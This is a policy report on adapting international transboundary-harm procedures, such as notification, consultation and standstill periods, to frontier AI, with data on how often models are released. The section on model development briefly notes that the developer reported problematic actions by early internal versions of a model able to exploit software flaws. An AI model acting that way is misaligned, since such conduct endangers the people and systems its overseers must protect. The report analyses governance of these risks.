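# Transboundary risk assessment and the pace of frontier AI releases

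## Prior assessment of cross-border risks and why it is proposed for frontier AI

In a transboundary assessment, a state studies the harm that a dangerous activity could do in other countries, and notifies and consults their governments, before permitting the activity. The procedure is part of international environmental law and usually applies to dams, oil refineries and nuclear power stations. Researchers in law and AI policy now propose similar duties for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The main difficulty is timing, because the environmental procedure takes months or years, while companies release new frontier models weeks or months apart.

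Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates the problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. People use that software in practically every country, so misuse of the model could do damage well beyond the United States. Anthropic did not release the model to the public and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* lists these partners as twelve American technology companies and 40 other organisations.

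About a week after the announcement, The Decoder reported on a POLITICO survey of officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had not yet tested the model. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published its own results within six days of the announcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. The European Commission was still seeking information and access on 28 May, seven weeks after the announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

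A government that first hears of such a model on the day of its release can repair its own systems and ask for access. But it is too late to comment on the safeguards or the choice of first recipients before the developer settles them. In this case, Anthropic's staff had also been using an early version for six weeks. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, but chose them itself.

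### The duty to prevent transboundary harm

Under international law, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other states. The fullest written version of this duty is the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts texts to codify and develop international law. Article 3 requires the state of origin, the state where a risky activity takes place or that has jurisdiction over it, to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. An affected state is any state that the activity may significantly harm, even if it doesn't border the state of origin. The definition of risk covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, which is the kind of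 risk most arguments about AI catastrophe concern.

The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) describes the duty as one of due diligence. A state breaches it by careless conduct, and harm alone does not prove a breach. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. Risk is judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so an activity can be risky even if the people running it are unaware of the danger. The state of origin must also keep looking for activities that carry such a risk. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake.

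The commentary cites the *Alabama* arbitration between the United States and Britain on how much care a state owes. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal seemed to favour the more demanding American definition, and it criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, a state of origin could not excuse itself simply because it had no statute on frontier models. In a resolution on the environment beyond national jurisdiction, the Institute of International Law (2025) concluded that due diligence includes precautionary measures wherever an activity may entail serious or irreversible harm.

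The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, according to Pemmaraju (2023) in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, and in 2015 the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them. The duty of prevention behind them has firmer standing, because the International Court of Justice confirmed it as part of international law in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The detailed procedure binds states mainly through treaties, especially the Espoo Convention on environmental impact assessment, adopted in Finland in 1991. The convention had 45 parties by September 2019, according to the International Association for Impact Assessment's fact sheet *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*. An amendment that would open it to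 every UN member needed two more ratifications to take effect, according to UN Today's *When decisions cross borders*. The convention uses a list of activities, such as power stations, pipelines and mines, that does not include training an AI model.

### The steps and what they give the affected state

The table combines the Commission's articles with the Espoo procedure. UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, explains that procedure for the public in *The right to have your voice heard*.

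| Step | What the state of origin does | What the affected state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Checks whether the activity may cause significant harm abroad | A right to request notification, with reasons, if it learns of the activity by other means |
| Impact assessment | Studies the likely harm, the alternatives (including no project at all), possible safeguards and gaps in knowledge | Evidence that it could not gather from outside, with a summary for lay readers |
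| Notification | Sends word of the risk and the information behind it | A warning no later than the state of origin's own public receives one |
| Reply | Waits for an answer before it authorises the activity | Time to decide whether to take part |
| Consultation | Discusses preventive measures in good faith | A chance to change the design, the safeguards or the monitoring |
| Decision | Takes the comments into account and decides | The decision and the reasons for it |
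| Monitoring | Shares information while the activity runs and reports emergencies at once | A means of checking the predictions, and early word of an accident |

The wait for a reply is a standstill period, during which the state of origin may not authorise the activity because notification or consultation is still under way. Under the Commission's articles, the state of origin gives notice after an assessment indicates a risk. Under Espoo, it gives notice early, before the full documentation exists, so that the affected state can contribute information and its public can comment. For a frontier model, Espoo's approach would require notice before anyone knew exactly what the model could do. The state of origin could wait for test results under the Commission's approach, but this would leave less time before release.

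Neither text gives the affected state a veto. If consultation fails, the state of origin may go ahead, provided it takes the other state's interests into account. It may also withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, though the Commission's articles still require it to share as much as it can in good faith. For a frontier model, this exception could cover much of what an affected state would most want to know, such as how the model was trained or which software flaws the model has found.

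An invented case in UNECE's guide shows what a state can gain without a veto. The country of Fantasia plans a hydroelectric barrage on a river just below its border with Arcadia, where the rising water would flood farmland and threaten antiquities. Arcadia demands that Fantasia withdraw or substantially alter the scheme. After months of consultation, Fantasia's experts propose a bypass channel that keeps the water lower, and the Arcadians reluctantly accept. The story is a convenient one for the convention's own secretariat to tell, but it is realistic in that the objection worked because the design could still change. For an AI model, the equivalent change might be a stronger safeguard, or extra weeks for foreign software makers to repair their products before wider release.

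### How a frontier model comes about

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data, which for Mythos Preview included public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models. In post-training, the developer shapes the model into an assistant that behaves as intended. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at particular moments. Anthropic calls these snapshots. It also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which it used for some of its risk tests. Most of the evaluations in the system card concern the final snapshot.

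Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, often begins well before the public hears of it. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview suggested very strong general capabilities, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before wide use by its staff. That use began on 24 February 2026, and a limited preview for outside partners followed on 7 April. Anthropic withheld public release, the last stage for an ordinary model, because of what testing had shown about the model's ability to attack software.

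An assessment could take place at any of these stages, but the choice involves trade-offs. Before pretraining, a government can know the planned scale of the training run but little about the abilities that will result. Testing checkpoints would allow the developer to change course during training, although later training may make the results out of date. A review before internal deployment would cover harm that arises inside the company, which is a real concern because Anthropic reports problematic actions by early internal versions of Mythos Preview. The evidence is best just before a limited preview or a public release, but by then the developer has a finished product and strong reasons to release it.

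Under the EU's AI Act, placing a model on the market triggers binding obligations. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos because Anthropic had not placed the model on the market. However, EU guidelines count some internal use as placing on the market, according to The Decoder, for instance where that use is essential to a service offered in the EU.

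The United States has intervened just before a model's public release. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the request of the Trump administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, after the government had reportedly approved it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). A state of origin can therefore hold back a frontier model while examining its risks. But this was a domestic review, and no treaty obliged the United States to notify or consult other states that the model might affect.

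### The legal argument for extending the duty to AI

The Commission's articles are more useful as a template for AI rules than as rules that already apply to AI. They cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a limit the Commission chose to exclude the effects of monetary and socio-economic policy. According to the commentary, the harm must result from the physical nature of the activity and not from an intervening policy decision. A weapons stockpile is covered because it might explode by accident, not because someone might use the weapons in war. On this reasoning, an AI system that damaged a power grid by malfunctioning would be easier to include than a model that a hostile government used to attack the grid. Even such a malfunction differs from the physical processes the Commission had in mind.

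Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* contends that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, to be developed and deployed on their territory. The qualifier is warranted, because *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) describes a continuing controversy over whether states owe such diligence online as a matter of law or only as a voluntary norm. Just Security also concedes that state responsibility usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. An AI agent may act in ways that nobody predicted.

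In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the most ambitious argument. They start from the premise that experts disagree about the probability of human extinction through AI but generally accept that it is above zero. They then invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They treat this as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that these rules together require states to regulate AI development now.

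The argument depends heavily on the legal status of precaution, whose exact scope is still disputed, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Their conclusion that states have a duty to regulate also does not by itself require a transboundary assessment, because a state could meet that duty by licensing its own developers strictly without telling any other government. The obligation to notify and consult has to come from either the general duty of states to cooperate in preventing harm or a new agreement.

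Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts how much any advance procedure can achieve. Tran defines cross-border AI harm as harm whose impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state. The examples range from ChatGPT falsely linking an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal to catastrophes that no single government could handle. Because some of these harms appear only once people use a system in the real world, Tran wants more attention paid to liability and compensation afterwards. This is a good reason not to rely on prior assessment alone, but a much weaker reason to do without it, since no compensation scheme could make good the worst harms Tran lists.

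### Treaty proposals

Several proposed agreements would make assessment compulsory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In many of them, test results determine whether the developer may continue development or deploy the model. Under the treaty the paper recommends, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That goes well beyond Espoo, which leaves the final decision to the state of origin.

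A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so a compute threshold would allow notification before the model is finished. The proposed thresholds in the review start at 10²¹ operations, while the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* favours roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with evidence of exceptional capabilities. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of a million. A low threshold would produce many notices to foreign governments, while a high one might produce only a few and risk missing a more efficient model.

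Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a test can alter the results, and that the UK institute does not regard its evaluations as certificates of safety. These limits matter because the Commission's articles require notification only when the assessment indicates a risk. An inconclusive test would be enough to require notifying the affected states if developers had to show that a model was safe, as some of the proposals demand, but it might lead to no notice if governments had to show that the model was dangerous.

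Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, suggest a framework convention, a treaty that sets general commitments and leaves room for later detail. Their convention would be broad in scope but contain specific obligations on issues where states already agree. The Geneva Centre regards testing before deployment as the strongest point of agreement, which would make it a natural candidate for such an obligation. Consulting affected states is more demanding for a government, since it means showing rivals unfinished and commercially valuable technology.

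No treaty yet applies the sequence of assessment, notification and consultation to frontier AI by name. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024 to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Druzin and colleagues criticise it for not specifically addressing existential risk. The United Nations has announced a scientific panel of 40 experts to synthesise existing research and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum for discussion, but neither gives an affected state a right to be heard before a particular model is released. Most evidence on how assessment works for frontier models therefore comes from domestic rules and company practice, and it applies to relations between states only by analogy.

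## How long transboundary assessments and standstill periods last

When a state notifies another of a dangerous project, the affected state usually has one to six months to reply, but the whole assessment typically takes one to three years. The standstill period may end with the reply or continue through months of negotiation. It is easy to use the wrong figure when comparing these procedures with AI model releases, because six months, the number that appears most often in the legal texts, covers only the reply. It excludes the study before notification and any consultation afterwards.

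### Deadlines in the legal texts

The table below takes the International Law Commission's deadlines from the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The UN Watercourses Convention (Centre for International Law, *1997 Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*, 1997) covers dams, diversions and other projects on shared rivers. Craik (2008), in *The International Law of Environmental Impact Assessment*, counted only two binding treaties with detailed rules for carrying out assessments, the Espoo Convention and the Antarctic environmental protocol. The table also includes the statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay that gave rise to a leading court case on standstill periods.

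| Rules | Time to reply | Standstill period |
|---|---|---|
| International Law Commission's articles (2001) | Up to six months | Until the reply arrives or the time runs out |
| UN Watercourses Convention (1997) | Six months, plus six more if the evaluation is especially difficult | The time to reply, plus six months of consultation if the affected state asks for it |
| Antarctic protocol, Annex I (1991) | 90 days for comments | Until the treaty parties have had a chance to consider the draft assessment, but at most 15 months |
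| Espoo Convention (1991) | A "reasonable time", which the state of origin specifies | Until assessment and consultation are complete, with no fixed limit |
| River Uruguay statute (1975) | 180 days, after up to 30 days of screening | The time to reply, plus up to 180 days of negotiation |

The Commission's articles give the affected state at most six months to reply. In its commentary, a 2001 United Nations document, the Commission describes this as generally enough time for a state to evaluate the data and reach its own conclusion, provided the states cooperate in good faith. A treaty on frontier models could therefore allow only a few weeks for a reply and still follow the Commission's template, as long as the affected state had a fair chance to study the material.

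The six months for a reply start at notification, which follows the assessment, so they add to however long the assessment took. Consultation follows if either side requests it, and the states agree on a reasonable time frame when they begin. The articles do not expressly forbid the state of origin from authorising the activity while consultation continues.

They are also vague about what happens when a state is never notified. If that state requests a notification, the state of origin must answer "within a reasonable time". If the two then consult, the affected state may ask the state of origin to suspend the activity, but it has to do so only "where appropriate" and for "a reasonable period". A government would most want a firm standstill in this situation, because the state of origin has already decided that there is no significant risk.

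The Watercourses Convention has the longest fixed periods. A notified state has six months to study the plans, and it can obtain another six if the evaluation "poses special difficulty". If it then objects that the project would be inequitable or would cause significant harm, it can ask the state of origin to hold off for a further six months while the two states consult. The wait reaches eighteen months only if the affected state makes both requests, and the two states can agree on different periods. Many governments could truthfully claim special difficulty in evaluating a frontier model, because they have few people able to test one.

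The two texts also prohibit different things. The Watercourses Convention bars the state of origin from implementing the project or permitting others to do so, while the Commission's articles bar it only from deciding on authorisation. If a developer needs no licence to release a model, the second prohibition would have no practical effect. Article 6, which obliges the state of origin to require prior authorisation for activities within the scope of the articles, would therefore be as important for AI as the deadline itself. A government would also have to decide whether authorisation covers training, internal deployment or only public release.

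The Antarctic protocol sets a single cap on the delay, fifteen months from the circulation of a draft assessment. A state planning an activity likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact circulates the draft, and the other parties have 90 days to comment. The state cannot decide to proceed until the parties have had an opportunity to consider the draft at their annual meeting. They must receive it at least 120 days beforehand, so without the cap, a draft that narrowly missed the deadline for one meeting could wait about sixteen months for the next. Much of the delay in such a case comes from the meeting schedule, and an AI treaty body that met once a year would create the same problem however quickly it could test a model.

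Under the Espoo Convention, the states involved set the time limits. The state of origin specifies a reasonable time for the affected state's first reply, and the two states agree on a reasonable time frame for consultation. The state of origin must complete the assessment before it decides on the project, and its decision must take due account of the consultations. These duties indirectly create a standstill, because the state cannot properly decide until the assessment and consultations are finished. The standstill's only upper limit is what is reasonable.

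A dispute over whether a project needs the procedure can add months. Under Espoo, if the two states cannot agree whether significant cross-border harm is likely, either may put the question to an inquiry commission of three experts. If one side refuses to appoint its expert, filling the seats can take six months. The commission then has two months to give an opinion and may extend this by another two. The states could therefore wait ten months for an advisory opinion on whether notification was necessary. Whether significant harm is likely would probably be contentious for AI too, since experts disagree widely about how likely serious harm is.

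### The *Pulp Mills* case

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, decided in April 2010, the International Court of Justice examined what a state may do during a standstill and when the standstill ends. Uruguay had permitted two pulp mills on its side of the river, one planned by the Spanish company ENCE and one by the Finnish company Botnia. Argentina, on the opposite bank, complained that the mills would pollute the river and that Uruguay had not followed the procedure in the 1975 statute.

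Under the statute, a state planning works that could affect the river first informs a joint commission. The commission has up to 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If so, the other state receives a formal notification and has 180 days to respond, a period the commission can extend for a complex project. If it objects, the two governments have another 180 days to agree. Without an extension, these periods add up to 390 days, or about thirteen months. If negotiation fails, either state can take the dispute to the Court.

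Uruguay issued its initial environmental authorisations for both mills before it sent the assessments to Argentina. It then authorised construction before the negotiation period had ended. The Court held, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Uruguay was not allowed to authorise or carry out the works while the procedure was running. The Court reasoned that negotiation would be pointless if the state planning the works could go ahead without waiting for the outcome.

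Argentina also argued that Uruguay had to keep waiting until the Court gave judgment. The Court rejected this because the statute did not expressly extend the prohibition beyond the negotiation period, and the judges declined to infer an extension. They could decide whether Uruguay had complied with the statute, but they were not a final licensing authority for projects on the river. Once negotiation failed in early 2006, Uruguay was free to let construction continue. It did so at its own risk, because the Court could still find that the mills unlawfully damaged the river.

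The breach had few consequences for Uruguay. In July 2006, the Court had refused to order a halt to construction, and Botnia's mill opened in November 2007, more than two years before the judgment. By eleven votes to three, the Court found that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. It held that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open. A state of origin that ignored a standstill for an AI model might likewise lose in court only years after the release. The remedy would be even weaker if the developer had published the model's weights, since nobody can recall every copy.

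The Court's refusal to prolong the standstill is consistent with the Commission's reasons for denying affected states a veto. The United Nations commentary cites *Lake Lanoux*, an arbitration between France and Spain over a French hydroelectric scheme, in which the tribunal noted that an affected state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith. A standstill with no end would let such a state block a project permanently. The Commission also warned that states must not consult as a mere formality, with no real intention of finding a solution. A state of origin that had fixed its release date and refused to consider changing it would struggle to meet this standard.

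Even the Watercourses Convention, which bars a project from going ahead "without the consent" of the notified states, does so only during the time they have to reply. If a state does not reply in that time, the project may proceed. If that state later claims compensation, it may also receive less, because the state of origin can deduct costs it would have avoided had the other state objected in time. Under Espoo, a state that does not answer within the specified time loses its right to take part in the rest of the procedure. These rules would matter a great deal for AI, because a single model could require notifying well over a hundred governments, some of which would probably never reply.

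*Pulp Mills* also established that general international law requires an environmental assessment where an industrial project may cause significant cross-border harm, even if no treaty requires one. Grant and Kent, who study the timing of such assessments, write that the state must produce the assessment before it begins the activity. They add that scholars have paid little attention to timing, although courts and tribunals have noted it. The rule sets the order of events but doesn't specify a number of days for any of them.

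### How long the procedure takes in practice

UNECE's *Review of Implementation of the Convention* (2008), which covers the use of the Espoo Convention from 2003 to 2005, has the best available figures on duration. States were asked in a questionnaire how long their procedures took on average, in total and for each step. The table shows the main replies about whole procedures.

| State | Type of project | Duration |
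|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Renovation of a power plant | 8 months |
| Bulgaria | Nuclear power plant | 15 months |
| Romania | Procedures in general | 1 to 1.5 years |
| Finland and Norway | Procedures in general | 1 to 2 years |
| Netherlands | Industrial projects | 1 to 2 years |
| Austria | Procedures in general | 1 to 3 years |
| Croatia | Flood protection | 2 years |
| Kyrgyzstan | One abandoned project | 2.5 years |
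| United Kingdom | Marine dredging | 3 years |
| Croatia | Hydropower plant | Begun in 2001 and still running in May 2006 |

Only Estonia reported a procedure of less than a year. Poland answered "at least one year", Slovakia "several years" and Denmark "highly variable". Austria said its range depended on whether the states held extended consultations and whether the developer changed the project. In Hungary, broad public interest and political attention lengthened the procedure.

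Individual steps were much shorter, and most took between one and six months. Notification and response took about a month in Lithuania, four to six weeks in Romania and ten weeks in France. Comments on the assessment documents took two months in Lithuania, while consultation on them took five months in Switzerland. Romania's review stage generally lasted six to eight weeks but took six months for a nuclear plant.

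The replies also show how states interpret the "reasonable time" that Espoo leaves undefined. Germany normally allowed 30 days for a reply to a notification, the Czech Republic allowed 30 days with a possible extension of 30 more, and Norway allowed at least six weeks. In ordinary European practice, the deadline is therefore far shorter than the six months in the Watercourses Convention, but the whole procedure still takes a year or more. Shortening the deadline would save only a small part of that time.

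These figures are rough because they are the states' own replies, which UNECE summarised without defining when a procedure begins and ends. Although the question asked for averages, several states described a single project. Germany could not list its procedures because its federal authorities had no obligation to collect the data. In the one case where both sides reported on the same steps, they disagreed. Bulgaria, which was planning a nuclear plant, said that notification took about two months and public hearings six. Romania, the affected state, reported four weeks for notification and four months for hearings.

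The sample is also old and consists mostly of power stations, motorways and railways. It is good evidence that a full procedure for a large construction project rarely takes less than a year, but it only weakly supports estimates of how long governments would need for a product they could test on a computer.

Consultation varies in length more than any other step. In an earlier survey, UNECE's *Review of Implementation* (2004), the Netherlands reported that consultation took between three weeks and three months, while France said it could exceptionally last two years. France also had to extend deadlines for disputed projects. Sweden once received a final decision years after the assessment had ended, so a completed consultation does not guarantee a prompt decision.

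The cross-border element accounts for only part of this time. Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland told UNECE that a transboundary assessment generally took, or should have taken, as long as a domestic one. Large projects in these countries need lengthy studies and public hearings anyway, and much of the foreign consultation can run alongside them. But many countries have no long domestic approval procedure for frontier AI, so consulting other states would delay a release by the full length of the consultation.

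### What takes up the time and what AI would share

Field studies are the most obvious reason environmental assessments take so long. The developer has to describe the surrounding environment, compare alternatives and predict the effects, and a survey of fish or migrating birds may have to cover several seasons. In a dispute over smelter fumes, cited in the Commission's commentary, the tribunal called the scientific investigation "probably the most thorough" ever made of an area polluted by industrial smoke. Testing an AI model does not require observation over several seasons, and evaluators can run many tests at once.

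The damage from a model that can attack software also depends on how well hospitals, banks and power grids in the affected state protect their systems, which tests of the model would not show. For environmental harm, Espoo requires the affected state to supply reasonably obtainable information about its own environment when the state of origin asks. An affected state would have to gather comparable information about its infrastructure, and might hesitate to share it because a list of weak points would be useful to an attacker.

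Translation caused frequent delays in the Espoo cases. Austria and Germany complained of extra cost and delay after receiving documents only in Czech. Hungary had difficulty meeting deadlines because translation was slow, and it translated the table of contents first to find out which parts it needed. Even small differences between related languages, such as the Scandinavian ones, can hinder participation, according to the Finnish Environment Institute's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention* (2003). Machine translation has since removed much of this work. It would help less where governments wanted certified legal texts or the documents were too sensitive for an outside translation service.

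Public comment takes a roughly fixed amount of time, because people need several weeks to find the documents, read them and respond. Germany allowed six to eight weeks for the assessment documents. Espoo also requires the state of origin to give the foreign public an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of its own public. A procedure for AI could save these weeks by consulting only governments, which might be justified in some cases to keep software flaws secret. But this would exclude the people who bear the risk and independent researchers who might notice something officials missed.

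Governments would hardly negotiate faster just because the subject was AI. Much of the delay reported in the Espoo replies had nothing to do with science. Hungary reported substantial delays from using diplomatic channels and considered direct contact points vital. Norway had trouble with mismatched procedural timetables, Sweden with summer holidays, and the United Kingdom with getting other states to say whether they wished to take part. An AI assessment would involve the same foreign ministries, and probably security agencies too.

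Better preparation can prevent some of these delays. The Finnish Environment Institute's guidance advises states to contact each other informally before the formal notification and to agree on a timetable at the start. It also recommends including full information about the project in the first notification, which saves a round of correspondence. These measures shorten the gaps between steps without reducing the time for study.

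Changing the project also takes time, but such changes are often what the affected state wants from consultation. Croatia had difficulty amending assessment documents after the affected state commented, because that state had not helped decide what the assessment should cover. An AI developer would face a similar delay if it added a safeguard at a foreign government's request and then had to repeat its tests. The length of the delay would depend on the extent of the change, since adding a filter on the model's answers takes less work than further training.

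The number of affected states could make an AI procedure slower than an environmental one. Most Espoo cases involve one or a few neighbours, whereas people in almost every country can use a widely released model. Craik describes a similar difficulty with harm to the global commons, such as the high seas, where an activity may affect the rights of all states and there is no obvious institution to notify or consult. Espoo avoids the problem by excluding impacts "exclusively of a global nature". The Commission's articles partly address it by allowing a state of origin that cannot identify every affected state in advance to notify the others once it learns of them. The procedure can then continue in the meantime, but states notified late lose their chance to comment before authorisation.

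### Consultation as more than a source of predictions

Neil Craik argues that assessment has purposes beyond predicting harm. If prediction were its only purpose, better tests could in principle replace most of the procedure. In later work, he accepts that the duty to assess comes partly from the duty to prevent harm, as the International Court of Justice has held, but he argues that the Court has neglected a second source of equal standing, the duty of states to cooperate. As a result, in his view, the Court treats notice and consultation as a technical afterthought in a fixed sequence, where a state first studies whether there is a risk and notifies other states only if it finds one.

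On Craik's account, these steps are central because they oblige a government to explain its plans to the people it may endanger and to take their interests seriously. They also give states an orderly way to handle disputes that have political as well as scientific causes. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would do neither, because a state of origin could correctly calculate that a new model carried a one per cent risk of severe damage abroad without settling whether the other country ought to accept that risk.

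The Espoo record gives this argument some support. In its guidance, the Finnish Environment Institute credits transboundary assessments with easing tension, because they provide information before rumours develop and let foreign citizens present their opinions. Switzerland reported greater awareness of environmental consequences and better public participation. The United Kingdom reduced the area of a dredging project, Norway reported that the convention had helped to halt another, and Kyrgyzstan described substantial environmental improvements to the design of a gold mine. Sweden, however, was not aware of any such benefits. These are governments' judgements of their own procedures, and nobody can know what the projects would have looked like without consultation.

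Craik's argument implies that faster tests would shorten the technical part of an AI assessment, but not the time officials in the affected state need to understand the results, consult their own experts and agree on a position. The argument does not justify any particular length of standstill. A month of discussion while the developer can still change the model may serve cooperation better than a year of correspondence after the main decisions.

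It also leaves open why a powerful state of origin would agree to wait. In the book, Craik attributes the detailed rules in the Espoo and Antarctic treaties partly to the need for reciprocity, where each state accepts duties similar to those it expects of others. He contrasts them with a draft agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, which relied mainly on each country's existing rules and stalled. The Canadian and American federal laws covered only federal projects and approvals, while Mexico's covered a wider range, so Mexico would have had to notify its neighbours about many kinds of project that they would not have had to notify it about.

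European neighbours often exchange roles, so a state that waits for a neighbour's reply this year may want the same consideration for its own rivers next year. With frontier AI, a few countries host most of the leading developers and would do nearly all of the waiting. They would need another reason to accept a standstill, such as access to foreign markets or the prospect that rival developers' home states would accept the same delay.

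## How fast frontier models are released and how long they are tested

In the first half of 2026, the leading AI developers together released a new flagship model about every eight days. A single developer typically took seven or eight weeks to improve on its own best model, and a large step in capability took roughly six to nine months. Outside evaluators often had about a week to test a model before its release. The interval that matters for a transboundary assessment depends on what would trigger one. Notifying other states of every release would require dozens of notices a year, while notifying them only of large steps in capability would require just a few.

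### Counting releases

*The Release Clock* (2026), a newsletter article, reports the shortest interval between releases. It counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models released between March 2023 and July 2026 by seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. The article leaves out image and video models and counts a family of models launched on the same day as one release.

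Much of this fall reflects the growing number of companies releasing frontier models. Seven developers that each released a model every eight weeks would together release one every eight days. The figures for individual developers are therefore more informative. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Google's gap widened in 2026.

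Even these figures exaggerate how much faster development has become. Developers used to save their improvements for an occasional flagship, and now they also release smaller updates in between. That change can raise the release rate only once, so *The Release Clock* warns against relying on its own headline projection that the industry will release a new model every day by 2029.

R&D World (2026) reports that the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in early 2026. The magazine attributes both numbers to "one tracker" and names neither the tracker nor the developer, so it is unclear whether minor updates count as releases. Other evidence also suggests that releases have become more frequent, but the exact numbers deserve little weight on their own.

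As a check, the table gives the date of each public release from January to mid-June 2026 with which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google beat its own previous best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into a single score. The table excludes OpenAI's Pro models, which are more powerful versions of its standard ones, both as releases and as previous bests. Including them would change the points gained but not the dates, because OpenAI released the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same days as the standard models. The first gap between releases for each company runs from its last model of 2025 that beat its previous best.

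| Developer | Model | Release date (2026) | Days since its previous best | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 56 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 73 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 | 2.0 |
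| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 | 2.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 93 | 1.6 |

The median of these eight gaps is about 52 days, close to the unnamed tracker's 49, but the gaps range from 12 to 93 days. A rule based on the average would often be wrong about the next release. The result also depends on leaving out cheaper and smaller models. OpenAI, for example, released two reduced versions of GPT-5.4 12 days after the full one.

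A count of frontier releases can miss a model. According to *The Release Clock*, Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, yet Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 with a score just below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. An international body that had to act on each frontier release would need its own definition of a frontier release, and developers would have reason to dispute that definition.

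### Changes of lead and steps in capability

Another measure of the pace is how long the top model keeps its lead. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Since early 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which credits the figures to the Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee.

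The index has wide margins of error, so some of these changes may not be real. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, but the uncertainty range for each model is about 158 to 170. If a treaty required assessment only of a new top-ranked model, the legal duty would depend on differences that the index cannot reliably detect.

The ranking also depends on who is judging. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, recalls that the model widely considered best changed four times in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 ended the month in first place and, in most practitioners' view, stayed there for a couple of months. On Epoch's index, however, Opus 4.5 scored nearly four points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier.

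Large improvements are much less frequent. Epoch AI compares a difference of eight points on its index to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes about seven months. Anthropic's models gained slightly more than eight points in the six months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. No single release in the table gained eight points. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each gained less than a point.

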